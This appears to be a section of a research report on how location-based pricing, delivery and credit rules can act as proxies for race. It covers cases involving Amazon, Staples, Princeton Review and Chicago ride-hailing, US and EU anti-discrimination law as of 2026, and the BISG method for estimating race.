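Boston's gap in Amazon same-day delivery was the hardest to explain by cost. Boston magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury* reports that the service covered the ZIP codes on every side of Roxbury, a district about 59% Black and 15% white, but not Roxbury's three. Amazon was already delivering nearby, so distance was probably not the obstacle. Amazon could still have excluded Roxbury by choosing ZIP codes strictly by their number of Prime members. An Amazon vice president said that demographics played no role.

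Amazon changed its same-day delivery map within weeks, after complaints from politicians and campaigners. It promised to add Roxbury, the Bronx and Chicago's South Side. Retail Dive reports that it then extended the promise to every ZIP code in the cities with the service, including any it added later.

### Two ZIP codes in Washington

In June 2022 Amazon stopped using its own branded vans for Prime deliveries in 20019 and 20020, two mostly Black, low-income ZIP codes east of the Anacostia River in Washington, D.C. It relied instead on outside carriers such as UPS and the US Postal Service. Prime members there still paid the full price of $139 a year.

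The city's attorney general sued in December 2024. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8* put the number of Prime members in the two ZIP codes at about 48,000 and gave these figures for parcels that arrived within two days:

| Area | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 20019 | over 72% | 25% |
| 20020 | over 72% | 24% |
| Whole District | not given | over 74% |

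This is better evidence of a rule's effect than a map from a single moment. The residents and their distance from the warehouse hardly changed in two years, and deliveries across the city got faster, so Amazon's decision almost certainly caused most of the drop.

Amazon said it acted only to protect its drivers, who had suffered "specific and targeted acts" in the two ZIP codes. It told Insurance Journal that since 2022 it had still delivered nearly 1.5 million Prime-eligible products there within two days, and that it always showed customers an expected arrival date at checkout. According to the same report, Amazon's former restaurant delivery service also excluded one of the two ZIP codes.

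The suit accused Amazon of violating the District's consumer protection law by hiding the exclusion from people who were paying for fast delivery. It did not allege race discrimination. The attorney general alleged that when members complained, Amazon's staff told them the delays were "never on purpose" or implied that they were one-off problems. The attorney general accepted that a company may change its operations to protect its workers, provided it tells customers how their service will suffer. If Amazon had announced the change, most of the complaint would have had no basis, even though the deliveries would have been just as slow.

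The case ended in a settlement on 1 October 2026, before any ruling on whether Amazon had broken the law. According to the attorney general's announcement, which Prince Of Petworth (2026) reprinted in *DC AG*, Amazon will refund $7.25 million in membership fees and pay a $1 million penalty. The refunds average about $150 for each of the 48,000 members in the original complaint. Amazon had ended the exclusion in April 2026. The settlement lets it exclude areas again, with safeguards meant to ensure customers know what they are paying for.

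### Discounts near a rival's shop

In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* found that the website of Staples, an office supplies chain, charged different prices in different ZIP codes. The newspaper simulated visits from more than 42,000 ZIP codes, according to WORLD's *Only deal in town*. The article gives the example of a stapler that cost one customer $15.79 and another, a few towns away, $14.29.

Staples appeared to offer discounts to customers within about 20 miles of a rival's shop. These customers are more likely to go elsewhere, so offering them a lower price makes commercial sense. RetailWire's *Variable Online Pricing Gaining More Attention* reports that Staples said only that prices varied by geography for several reasons, including the costs of doing business.

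The *Journal* tested whether prices were related to race, income, population and other characteristics of each ZIP code. Distance to a rival's shop had by far the strongest correlation and seemed to explain over 90% of the pattern, according to a passage quoted by mathbabe (2013). Staples is therefore unlikely to have been setting prices by race, but customers of different races may still have paid different prices on average.

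Suppose 90% of a shop's well-off customers and 70% of its poor customers live within 20 miles of a rival, and everyone farther away pays $1.50 more. Distance alone would explain the price differences, even if income were added to the analysis. Yet 30% of poor customers would pay the higher price, compared with 10% of well-off ones. A similar gap would appear between racial groups if one were more likely to live far from a rival.

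Average income was $59,900 in the ZIP codes where Staples charged less and $48,700 in those where it charged more, according to an account carried by MacSurfer. VentureBeat attributes this gap to the shortage of shops in poorer rural and urban areas. The rival-shop rule had exceptions. Customers in Manhattan, the Bronx and Staten Island were regularly charged more even though Staples had competitors there, while those in Brooklyn and Queens almost always got the discount.

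The published results don't compare prices by race, and it isn't obvious whether Black or white customers paid more. Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to live in large cities, where rival shops tend to be closer, so a rule that charged poorer areas more could still have favoured Black customers overall.

### Regional prices for tutoring

The tutoring company Princeton Review varied its prices by much larger areas. Vafa, Haigh and colleagues, a group of Harvard students, noticed this first. For *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, they entered 33,000 ZIP codes into the company's website and found three prices that seemed to depend on region. ProPublica then collected prices for the most expensive package and found four prices.

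Larson, Mattu and Angwin, in *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, matched the prices to census data for 26,892 areas. They found, as mentioned near the start of this report, that Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely as others to face a higher price. To check whether this was only because Asian residents lived in richer places, the reporters divided the areas at the national median income. The ratio was 2.2 in the poorer areas and 1.4 in the richer ones. Leaving out the New York area, where everyone saw the top price, didn't change the results much.

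Flushing, in the New York borough of Queens, shows how a regional rule can produce this. One ZIP code there was 70.5% Asian and had a median income of $41,884, below the national figure, yet its residents saw the highest price, as did everyone else in New York City, rich or poor. Residents of affluent neighbourhoods in Dallas saw the lowest price.

Princeton Review told ProPublica that prices reflected its costs and local competition, because even its online tutors usually lived near their students. It called the difference in impact incidental. The company's undated *Pricing FAQs* gives the same reasons and answers "No" when asked whether certain groups pay more, saying the company considers only where a family lives. Asian families could still pay more on average under prices set only by location, and ProPublica's figures indicate that they did.

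Controlling for income doesn't test the company's explanation, because tutors' pay depends on the whole local labour market, and a poor neighbourhood in an expensive city may have costly tutors. Princeton Review also set only a handful of prices for large regions, some spanning several states, so thousands of the 26,892 areas may share a single pricing decision and not count as separate evidence. If many Asian Americans live in regions where tutors are expensive, the company's explanation would account for the pattern by itself. ProPublica couldn't test this because it had no data on tutors' pay.

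ProPublica described the price differences as legal and unintended. Asian residents made up a little over 8% of the population in the higher-priced areas, compared with 4.9% nationally, so about nine in ten people facing the higher prices were not Asian.

### Ride-hailing fares in Chicago

Uber and Lyft charge for the distance and duration of a trip, and raise fares where requests are high relative to available drivers. Chicago requires such companies to publish trip data, which Pandey and Caliskan (2020) used in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* to compare fares with the racial make-up of neighbourhoods.

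They started with about 100 million trips made between November 2018 and September 2019, and kept roughly 68 million after removing shared rides and incomplete records. They then averaged the fare per mile for each census tract and calculated

d = (average fare in tracts below a threshold − average fare in tracts above it) / standard deviation of fares

With a threshold of 50% non-white residents, d would be −0.33 if fares averaged $3.00 a mile below the threshold and $3.20 above it, with a standard deviation of $0.60. Pandey and Caliskan repeated the calculation across the range of thresholds and combined the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

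The combined figure for the share of non-white residents was −0.32 for the tracts where trips ended and −0.22 for those where they began. These figures mean that fares were higher in tracts with more non-white residents, by an amount that researchers conventionally call small. Poverty had a similar association with fares. Age had a much stronger one, with higher fares in tracts with younger residents.

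Busier tracts generally had higher fares, but tracts with more non-white residents had fewer trips, so high demand can't directly explain the racial pattern. Surge pricing depends on demand per driver. Suppose the city centre has 400 requests and 400 drivers, while a district farther south has 40 requests and 20 drivers. Demand in the southern district is a tenth as high, but there are two requests for every driver, so its fares rise.

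Drivers might be scarce because they avoid places with high crime, because they avoid Black neighbourhoods, or because the companies pay bonuses for driving elsewhere. In any of these cases, the pricing formula would raise fares for passengers. Pandey and Caliskan couldn't tell which explanation applied, if any, because the data cover only completed trips and omit unanswered requests and the location of idle drivers.

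Trips to tracts with more non-white residents also took longer per mile, and this association (−0.31) was almost the same size as the one for fares. Since the companies charge for time, some of the higher fare per mile is probably due to slower trips. The main results don't adjust for trip time.

Taxi fares in the same months had no significant association with the share of non-white residents, which suggests that something about ride-hailing prices was responsible. But the comparison is imperfect, because the taxi data covered 820 tracts instead of 1,159 and contained so many implausible fares, some above $1,000 a mile, that the researchers had to filter them statistically.

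The study also describes neighbourhoods rather than individual passengers. Only 14% of the trips were in majority non-white neighbourhoods, and a white visitor going there would have paid the same fare as a Black resident. Block Club Chicago (2020) quoted a rider who often felt the fare was too high for the distance. A rider can't tell from a single receipt whether the neighbourhood, the traffic or a shortage of drivers raised the fare.

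### Cheaper homes and slower internet

A minimum house price can have a similar effect. The online estate agency Redfin did not offer its own agents' services for homes below a certain price, which varied by area. Redfin said it lost money on cheap homes because it earned a percentage of the sale. For example, an agency that spends $4,000 on each sale and earns 1.5% of the price makes $3,500 on a $500,000 home and loses $1,750 on a $150,000 one.

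Homes in Black neighbourhoods tend to sell for less, partly because of redlining, so a minimum home price for service will usually exclude more of them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Redfin in 2020, alleging that sellers and buyers in mostly non-white areas were less likely to get its full service. Redfin denied discriminating. In 2022 it agreed to pay $4 million and extend its services to more low-priced homes. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether costs justified the minimums, or whether differences in cost explained why they varied by area.

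Internet providers often vary the service and keep the price the same. In 2022 The Markup collected over 800,000 offers from AT&T, Verizon, EarthLink and CenturyLink in 38 cities. All four companies sold fast connections in some neighbourhoods for the same price as very slow ones in others. In two thirds of the cities where The Markup could compare neighbourhoods by race, the least white neighbourhoods got the worst offers. In all 22 cities with digitised HOLC maps, the areas once graded red disproportionately got the worst offers.

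The providers denied discriminating and cited the cost of replacing old lines. As with Amazon's delivery vans, the cost per customer depends on how many households sign up, and fewer may do so in a poor area. Whatever the reason, a household paying the standard price for a slow line gets less for its money.

### Prices set for one customer

Staples and Princeton Review gave everyone in an area the same offer. Newer systems can vary prices by customer, using location as one of many factors to estimate what each person will pay. Someone far from a competing shop, for example, may accept a higher price.

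Customers can be offered different prices for reasons other than where they live. In a test published in December 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers look up the same groceries from the same shops at the same time on the delivery app Instacart. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, with gaps of up to 23%. Instacart said it had varied prices at random, without using personal data, and it ended the tests that month. Because the volunteers compared prices at the same shop, their results show that customers were offered different prices, but not that location was the reason. In the Staples test, the newspaper changed only the ZIP code, so the price differences it found were due to location.

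A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Like the Washington settlement, it relies on disclosure, and a customer who reads the notice still can't tell whether people in another neighbourhood pay less.

### How far anyone tested the firms' reasons

The cases with published measurements differ in how closely those measurements addressed the firm's own explanation:

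| Case | Firm's stated reason | What the researchers compared | Racial gap after allowing for that reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2016 | Number of Prime members | Access by race | Not measured |
| Amazon in Washington | Safety of drivers | Delivery speed before and after | Not measured |
| Staples | Costs of doing business | Price against race, income and distance to rivals | Not reported |
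| Princeton Review | Tutors' pay and competition | Price by race, in richer and poorer areas | Not measured |
| Ride-hailing in Chicago | Distance, time, and demand per driver | Fare per mile by race | Allowed for distance only |

The Chicago study came closest because it compared fares per mile, which removes at least one reason for charging more, the length of the trip. Larson and colleagues checked a rival explanation most carefully, but they checked income, which Princeton Review hadn't given as its reason.

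A better test would compare places where the firm's reason applies equally but the racial makeup differs, as ProPublica did when it compared car insurance prices in areas with similar losses. In Washington, the test would be whether Amazon kept its own vans in mostly white ZIP codes where drivers faced as many attacks. The attorney general didn't need that comparison, because hiding a delay from paying customers can mislead them whatever the reason for the delay.

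## What the law counts as proxy discrimination

Washington's attorney general settled with Amazon without having to show that anyone had used location in place of race. A discrimination claim can turn on whether someone did, and that depends on what counts as a proxy. Scholars disagree about the definition, and since July 2026 American credit regulation has used one of the narrowest.

### Four tests of one ZIP code

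The computer scientist Michael Tschantz surveyed the rival definitions in *What Is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022). Some depend on statistical association, some on cause and effect, and some on intention. Prince and Schwarcz look instead at why a variable is useful.

The invented districts of Riverside and Hillcrest show how far these tests diverge. Riverside's borrowers are 75% Black and 10% of them default. Hillcrest's are 25% Black and 6% default. A lender refuses everyone in Riverside's ZIP code, in one of three situations:

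- **Race-linked risk:** A model finds the ZIP code unaided. It predicts default only because Black borrowers default more often in both districts.
- **Factory closure:** A model finds the ZIP code unaided. It predicts default because a closure has hurt everyone in Riverside equally.
- **Biased manager:** The closure is still the reason for the defaults, but a manager picks the ZIP code to keep Black applicants out.

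| Is the ZIP code a proxy for race? | Race-linked risk | Factory closure | Biased manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usefulness test | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intention test | No | No | Yes |

Under a purely statistical test, the ZIP code is a proxy because it is correlated with race. Most facts about a person are too, so the test needs a cut-off. If the two districts have the same number of borrowers, the correlation between ZIP code and race is 0.5. The yes-or-no variable described earlier, which singled out 30 of 1,000 Black applicants and no white ones, has a correlation of only 0.12. A cut-off of 0.3 would count the ZIP code as a proxy even after a factory closure, but not the yes-or-no variable, even though it singled out only Black applicants.

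*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* criticises purely statistical definitions. One reason to agree is that a correlation of 0.5 does not show whether Riverside became mostly Black through redlining or by chance.

A causal test takes that history into account. Under this test, the ZIP code is a proxy if race affected where people live and therefore whether the lender refuses them, as we assume in the table. But in a city shaped by housing discrimination, almost any rule based on location would fail such a test, so someone still has to decide which causal paths from race to the decision are acceptable.

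Under the usefulness test, the ZIP code is a proxy if it is useful at least partly because it tracks race, as it is to the biased manager. Once the model includes race, Riverside's ZIP code no longer predicts default in the first situation but still does in the second.

This matches most people's idea of a stand-in, but "at least partly" sets no minimum. The FTC's car insurance study attributed about 13% of location's impact on African Americans to a proxy effect. Read literally, the phrase would make location a proxy even though most of its impact had another source.

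In 2025 the legal scholar Deborah Hellman asked whether using a proxy is wrong for the same reason as using race. If using race is wrong because it treats a group as inferior, the biased manager who uses ZIP code instead commits the same wrong. It is less clear that a lender does when nobody there knows why its model gives applicants from Riverside lower scores.

The wrong may instead be that a decision adds to the effects of past injustice, an idea Hellman developed in a 2018 essay on indirect discrimination. If so, even the factory closure could matter. Suppose Riverside depended on one factory because banks had refused for decades to lend to other businesses there. Refusing its residents now would make that old harm worse, even though the ZIP code isn't standing in for race. A law against disparate impact might cover this, but a law that banned only proxies would not.

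### The 2026 credit rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating "on the basis of" race and other protected attributes. From 1977 its implementing rule, Regulation B, also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". The rule's official commentary said that a neutral practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. A lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful practice could reasonably meet that need equally well.

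The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed the effects test on 21 July 2026. Neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected attribute. This is the intention test in the table. The biased manager is still liable for disparate treatment, but a lender whose model comes to rely on ZIP code without anyone intending it generally is not.

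How much this matters depends on whether the lender had a better option. Suppose a model that uses the ZIP code refuses 40% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones. Another model uses savings records instead, predicts default equally well, and refuses 28% of Black applicants and 22% of white ones. Under the old test, the first model could have been illegal because the second existed, but the new rule lets the lender keep the first even if it knows about the second.

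If no such alternative existed, the old test would probably have allowed the ZIP code too. A proxy that a model learned because it predicts default gives the lender a business reason for using it. In 2020, Prince and Schwarcz already listed traditional disparate impact liability among the ineffective remedies for proxy discrimination by AI. The rule therefore removes less protection than it may seem to, but the lost protection covered the cases that lenders could most easily have fixed.

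A harder case is a lender that learns from an analyst that the ZIP code works only by tracking race, but keeps using it because it is profitable. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means acting at least partly because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A court that applied this standard to credit would probably find that the lender knew about the harm but did not intend it.

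Industry groups asked the bureau to state that statistical gaps alone can't prove disparate treatment. The bureau declined, saying that courts were better placed to judge the evidence.

Intentional proxy discrimination will be difficult to prove. Prince and Schwarcz assume that an AI can't intend to discriminate independently of any human, so a claimant has to show that a person who designed or used the model intended to discriminate. They also point out that a firm may know which variables raise a price without understanding why. A lender that investigates has more to disclose in court than one that doesn't, which gives lenders a reason not to investigate.

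### Branches and advertisements

The rule also narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which matters for neighbourhoods because redlining often happens before anyone applies. The ban now covers only words and images, while the earlier commentary also covered "acts or practices". According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the old protections stopped lenders from choosing to keep branches and marketing out of Black communities.

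The bureau added that encouraging one group to apply does not count as discouraging people outside the intended audience. A lender that advertises only to a lookalike audience, or only in certain ZIP codes, therefore does not break the ban merely by leaving everyone else out. A lender would still break it by posting a sign that says credit is available only to people of one race.

### The argument over the text

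The CFPB's main argument is about the wording of the credit law. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its wording refers to the results of actions as well as intentions, and if this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, for instance, says no one may refuse or "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB found no comparable phrase in the credit law. It said the Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied only on congressional committee reports.

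Opponents replied in their comments that Congress had taken "on the basis of" from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. They also noted that the credit law requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The bureau answered that this wording could refer to degrees of intention, such as acting purposefully or merely knowingly.

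The bureau's position is probably hardest to reconcile with another part of the Fair Housing Act, section 805, which covers mortgages. Like the credit law, it forbids lenders to "discriminate" and doesn't mention effects, yet the Supreme Court said in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The bureau distinguished the two laws by their exemptions. Section 805 lets property appraisers consider factors other than race, and an appraiser who values a house lower because of the local schools isn't acting because of race. This exemption would be pointless unless the section covered unintended effects. The credit law's exemptions, by contrast, allow lenders to consider a protected attribute directly, such as age in a sound scoring system.

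Earlier court decisions don't settle whether the credit law covers disparate impact. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts had found that it does, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those judgments on other grounds. Two more had assumed it without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination, but those rejections are weak evidence of what the earlier Congress that passed the law meant.

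The bureau also gave policy reasons. It feared that lenders worried about disparate impact would adjust their decisions by race to even out the results, which might violate the Constitution. It said the old test could deter new products and burden developers of AI models that might widen access to credit. Opponents said the bureau had given no example of a lender balancing its decisions by race, and that approving one applicant doesn't require refusing another.

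They considered disparate impact especially important for automated models, where intent is hardest to prove. The bureau replied that lenders still can't use neutral criteria as a pretext. That ban doesn't help someone harmed by a proxy that nobody chose. For those cases, the bureau answered that Congress had decided not to make such effects illegal, so the dispute is again about what the statute says.

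### The lawsuits

About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposed rule, and most opposed it. Opponents have since filed two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, both nonprofits, filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026, with BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders check their models for discrimination.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the rule contradicts the Act and that the bureau failed to weigh its costs properly. It also objects to the 32-day comment period, which included Thanksgiving, and claims that the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, holds the post unlawfully. BLDS and SolasAI say they have already lost work as lenders respond to the change. If they are right, fewer lenders will discover what their models use as proxies.

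The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed the second case in Massachusetts on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described it as widening an ongoing legal battle. Both cases appear to be undecided.

A court could strike the rule down because of how the bureau made it, without deciding whether the Act covers disparate impact. In the meantime, people can still ask a court to adopt the old regulation's interpretation of the Act, because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation. But the Act protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. A successful challenge might therefore do little for someone refused credit while the rule was in force.

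### Mortgages and housing

The credit rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, so whether an applicant can bring a disparate impact claim under federal law now depends on the type of loan. If a lender uses the Riverside model for both credit cards and mortgages, a rejected mortgage applicant can still bring a claim under that Act, but a rejected credit card applicant can't.

The Supreme Court confirmed this kind of claim in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A nonprofit alleged that Texas had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas of Dallas and too few in white suburbs. By five votes to four, the Court accepted that such effects could break the law without proof of intent. But it held that a statistical gap isn't enough by itself, and that the claimant has to identify a policy that caused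 it.

This second condition could be hard to meet for a model with hundreds of inputs. A claimant who shows that a lender refuses Black applicants more often may still have to show which part of the model causes the gap. In the Riverside example the ZIP code is easy to identify, but if the lender deleted it and the model combined several weaker proxies, no single input would explain the gap.

The housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to delete its disparate impact regulations and leave the subject to the courts. The regulations date from 2013 and set out what each side must prove. HUD rewrote them in 2020, but a federal court blocked the new version before it took effect, and HUD restored the original approach in 2023. In a document from about August 2026, HUD still called the January text a proposed rule.

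Deleting the regulations would not undo the 2015 ruling, since an agency can't overrule the Supreme Court's reading of a statute. HUD says the change would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. But deleting them would remove a standard procedure for proving a claim, and courts might then develop different procedures.

The larger change may be in who brings cases, since private claimants and state governments will probably have to bring most of those about unintended proxies. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that the department will give priority to intentional discrimination, and that in December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its disparate impact rules under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programmes. Both changes follow an executive order of April 2025 that made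 it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible.

### What the states still enforce

In guidance issued on 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in lending, housing and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Massachusetts had already obtained a settlement from the student-loan company Earnest over its use of a variable, though nobody accused the company of choosing that variable to exclude people by race.

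New Jersey has gone further and adopted its own disparate impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The CFPB had given a similar warning about the old effects test.

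That conflict is real if a lender can close a racial gap only by treating applicants differently by race. It is much weaker if the lender can replace the ZIP code with savings in its model, because the new model treats applicants with the same finances alike. But choosing that model because it narrows the gap still involves considering race, and the lawsuit may show how much consideration of race a court will accept.

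Since January 2026, Illinois employment law has forbidden employers to use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected attributes. It separately forbids them to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, so a worker harmed by a model's unintended use of location would not need to prove that the ZIP code was a proxy. The law doesn't apply to lenders.

State rules can help people only in states that have them. A national credit card company could face a disparate impact claim over the Riverside model in one state but not in another. It might apply the strictest state's standard everywhere to avoid running several models, or keep the old model wherever the law allows.

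### Electricity meters in a Roma district

Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. A claimant doesn't have to show intent. Whoever applies the rule can defend it by showing that it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

The leading case on neighbourhoods is *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 16 July 2015. In one mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, the electricity company CHEZ had put meters on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres, where customers could read them. CHEZ said it was preventing tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop in the district, complained that she couldn't check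 her bills.

The Court treated Nikolova as not being Roma and held that she could still bring a claim. Anyone who suffers the same disadvantage from a measure aimed at an ethnic group has the same protection as the group's members. A white resident of Riverside could use this argument against a lender that refused loans to the whole ZIP code because most of its residents were Black.

The Court then considered two ways the practice might be illegal. If CHEZ had introduced or kept the high meters for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents, this was direct discrimination, even though the rule applied to everyone in the district. The Bulgarian court had to decide whether CHEZ had done so, but the Court of Justice listed evidence suggesting that it had. CHEZ used high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma. It had said in other proceedings that Roma were responsible for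 most of the tampering. When asked for evidence of the damage, it had replied that the problem was common knowledge.

If ethnic origin was not the reason, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. CHEZ would then have to show that tampering was a real problem in the district, that no less restrictive method would work equally well, and that the harm to residents was not excessive. The Court stressed that the high meters affected everyone in the district, including people who had never tampered, and that they were humiliating as well as inconvenient.

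The judgment would cover all three versions of the Riverside case. The biased manager's rule would be direct discrimination. If a model selected the ZIP code unaided, the lender would have to justify using it, whether the code predicts risk because it tracks race or because a factory closed. The lender would have a better defence in the factory case, since the extra risk is then a real feature of the place. But even there, a lender that could assess each applicant's own income would struggle to show that it needed to refuse the whole district.

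### Scoring by address in Germany

Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act forbids businesses to use a credit score calculated only from address data. If a score combines address data with other information, the company must tell the person beforehand and keep a record of doing so. The data must also be demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method.

A company can satisfy the ban on relying only on addresses by scoring people on address and age, even if the address determines nearly all of the score. The requirement for statistical relevance doesn't exclude a proxy either, because Riverside's ZIP code predicts default in every version of the example. Notice is perhaps more useful, since it at least lets people know that their neighbourhood may count against them. In Finland, by contrast, the man refused by Svea Ekonomi had to complain to the authorities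 to learn how the company's automated decisions worked.

The future of section 31 is uncertain. In December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if lenders rely heavily on it. The court left a German court to decide whether section 31 was compatible with that law. In 2024 the German government proposed a replacement that would have banned any use of address data in such scores, but the bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved before the 2025 election.

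### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of these systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Lenders must assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before they first use one.

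These are duties to investigate and document. The AI Act doesn't define a proxy or set a maximum gap between groups, so the directive applied in the CHEZ case still determines whether a lender's use of location is discriminatory. But the records could help a rejected applicant, who would otherwise have little chance of learning what the model used.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the credit-scoring duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The ban on indirect discrimination already applies to lenders' models, regardless of that timetable.

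## Estimating race when it is not recorded

To find out whether a lender's rule harms one racial group more than another, an auditor has to compare the groups, but American lenders outside the mortgage market generally can't ask applicants their race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes a narrow exception, which lets a lender invite applicants to state their race for compliance checks if answering is voluntary and doesn't affect the decision. Data are scarcer in much of Europe. The French and German censuses, for example, don't ask about race or ethnicity, so an auditor there lacks even neighbourhood figures.

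American auditors usually estimate race from names and addresses. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers developed it, and Meta now uses it to check its housing ads.

### How BISG works

BISG starts with the surname. The US Census Bureau publishes a racial breakdown of every surname held by at least 100 people. In an example from the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), 73% of people named Smith are non-Hispanic white, so anyone with that surname starts with a 73% probability of being non-Hispanic white.

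The next step updates this probability with the person's address. By Bayes' theorem,

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race, surname)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". No published table shows where Black people called Smith live, so BISG assumes that within each racial group, people with different surnames are spread over the city in the same way. The last term then reduces to the share of the whole group that lives in the area:

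P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Dividing each result by the total for all races makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take the four-neighbourhood city used earlier, and a surname whose bearers are half Black and half white. Neighbourhood 1 is home to 60% of the city's Black residents and 6.7% of its white residents. The two products are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.067 = 0.033, so the probability that a bearer there is Black is 0.30/0.333, or 90%. If 600 people have the surname and BISG's assumption holds, the full picture is:

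| Neighbourhood | Black bearers | White bearers | Estimated probability of being Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| 2 | 75 | 40 | 65% |
| 3 | 30 | 110 | 21% |
| 4 | 15 | 130 | 10% |

The estimates are right on average in every neighbourhood but badly wrong for the 15 Black bearers in neighbourhood 4 and the 20 white bearers in neighbourhood 1, who each get only a 10% probability of belonging to their own group. BISG relies on the same link between address and race that makes an address a proxy, so it errs most for people who live outside their group's usual areas. If the city were fully integrated, every estimate would return to 50% because addresses would give the auditor no information about race.

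The method depends on addresses more for some groups than for others. The CFPB tested it on 190,435 mortgage applications for which it knew the applicant's reported race. The table shows the correlation between each estimate and the reported race.

| Information used | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname only | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Address only | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
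| Both (BISG) | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) relies mainly on surnames to identify Hispanic and Asian applicants, but for Black applicants the address is a better predictor. For American Indian applicants, the correlation between estimated and reported race was only 0.06, so BISG is almost useless for measuring how lenders treat them.

When the CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applicants, a randomly chosen Black applicant had a higher estimated probability of being Black than a randomly chosen applicant who was not Black 95% of the time. BISG still overestimated the Black share of applicants, at 7.5% compared with the reported 6.2%, probably because it used figures for the whole population, which is less white than the pool of mortgage applicants.

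### First names, married names and rare names

A variant called BIFSG also uses the first name, multiplying the result by P(first name | race). It also assumes that first names are independent of surnames and addresses within each racial group. If a first name is three times as common among Black people as among white people, the estimated probability that someone with that name and the example surname in neighbourhood 4 is Black rises from 10% to 26%. This improves estimates for people who live outside their group's usual areas, but only if they have distinctive first names.

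The independence assumptions often fail. Relatives who share a surname may live near each other, for instance. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) examines women who took the surname of a husband of another race, whose names indicate the husband's race instead of their own. Leaving aside women whom the method wrongly adds to the group, the resulting error in a group's average outcome is

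bias = m(1 − m)(aₒ − aₘ)δ / (m aₘ + (1 − m) aₒ)

Here m is the share of the group's women who have such a surname, aₘ is the average probability the method gives these women of belonging to their own race, aₒ is the same average for the group's other women, and δ is the difference in outcomes between the two sets of women. If m is 20%, aₘ is 30%, aₒ is 80%, and loan approval rates differ by 10 points, the error is about 1.1 points. That is small compared with most of the gaps in this report, but it could matter for groups whose women often marry men of another race.

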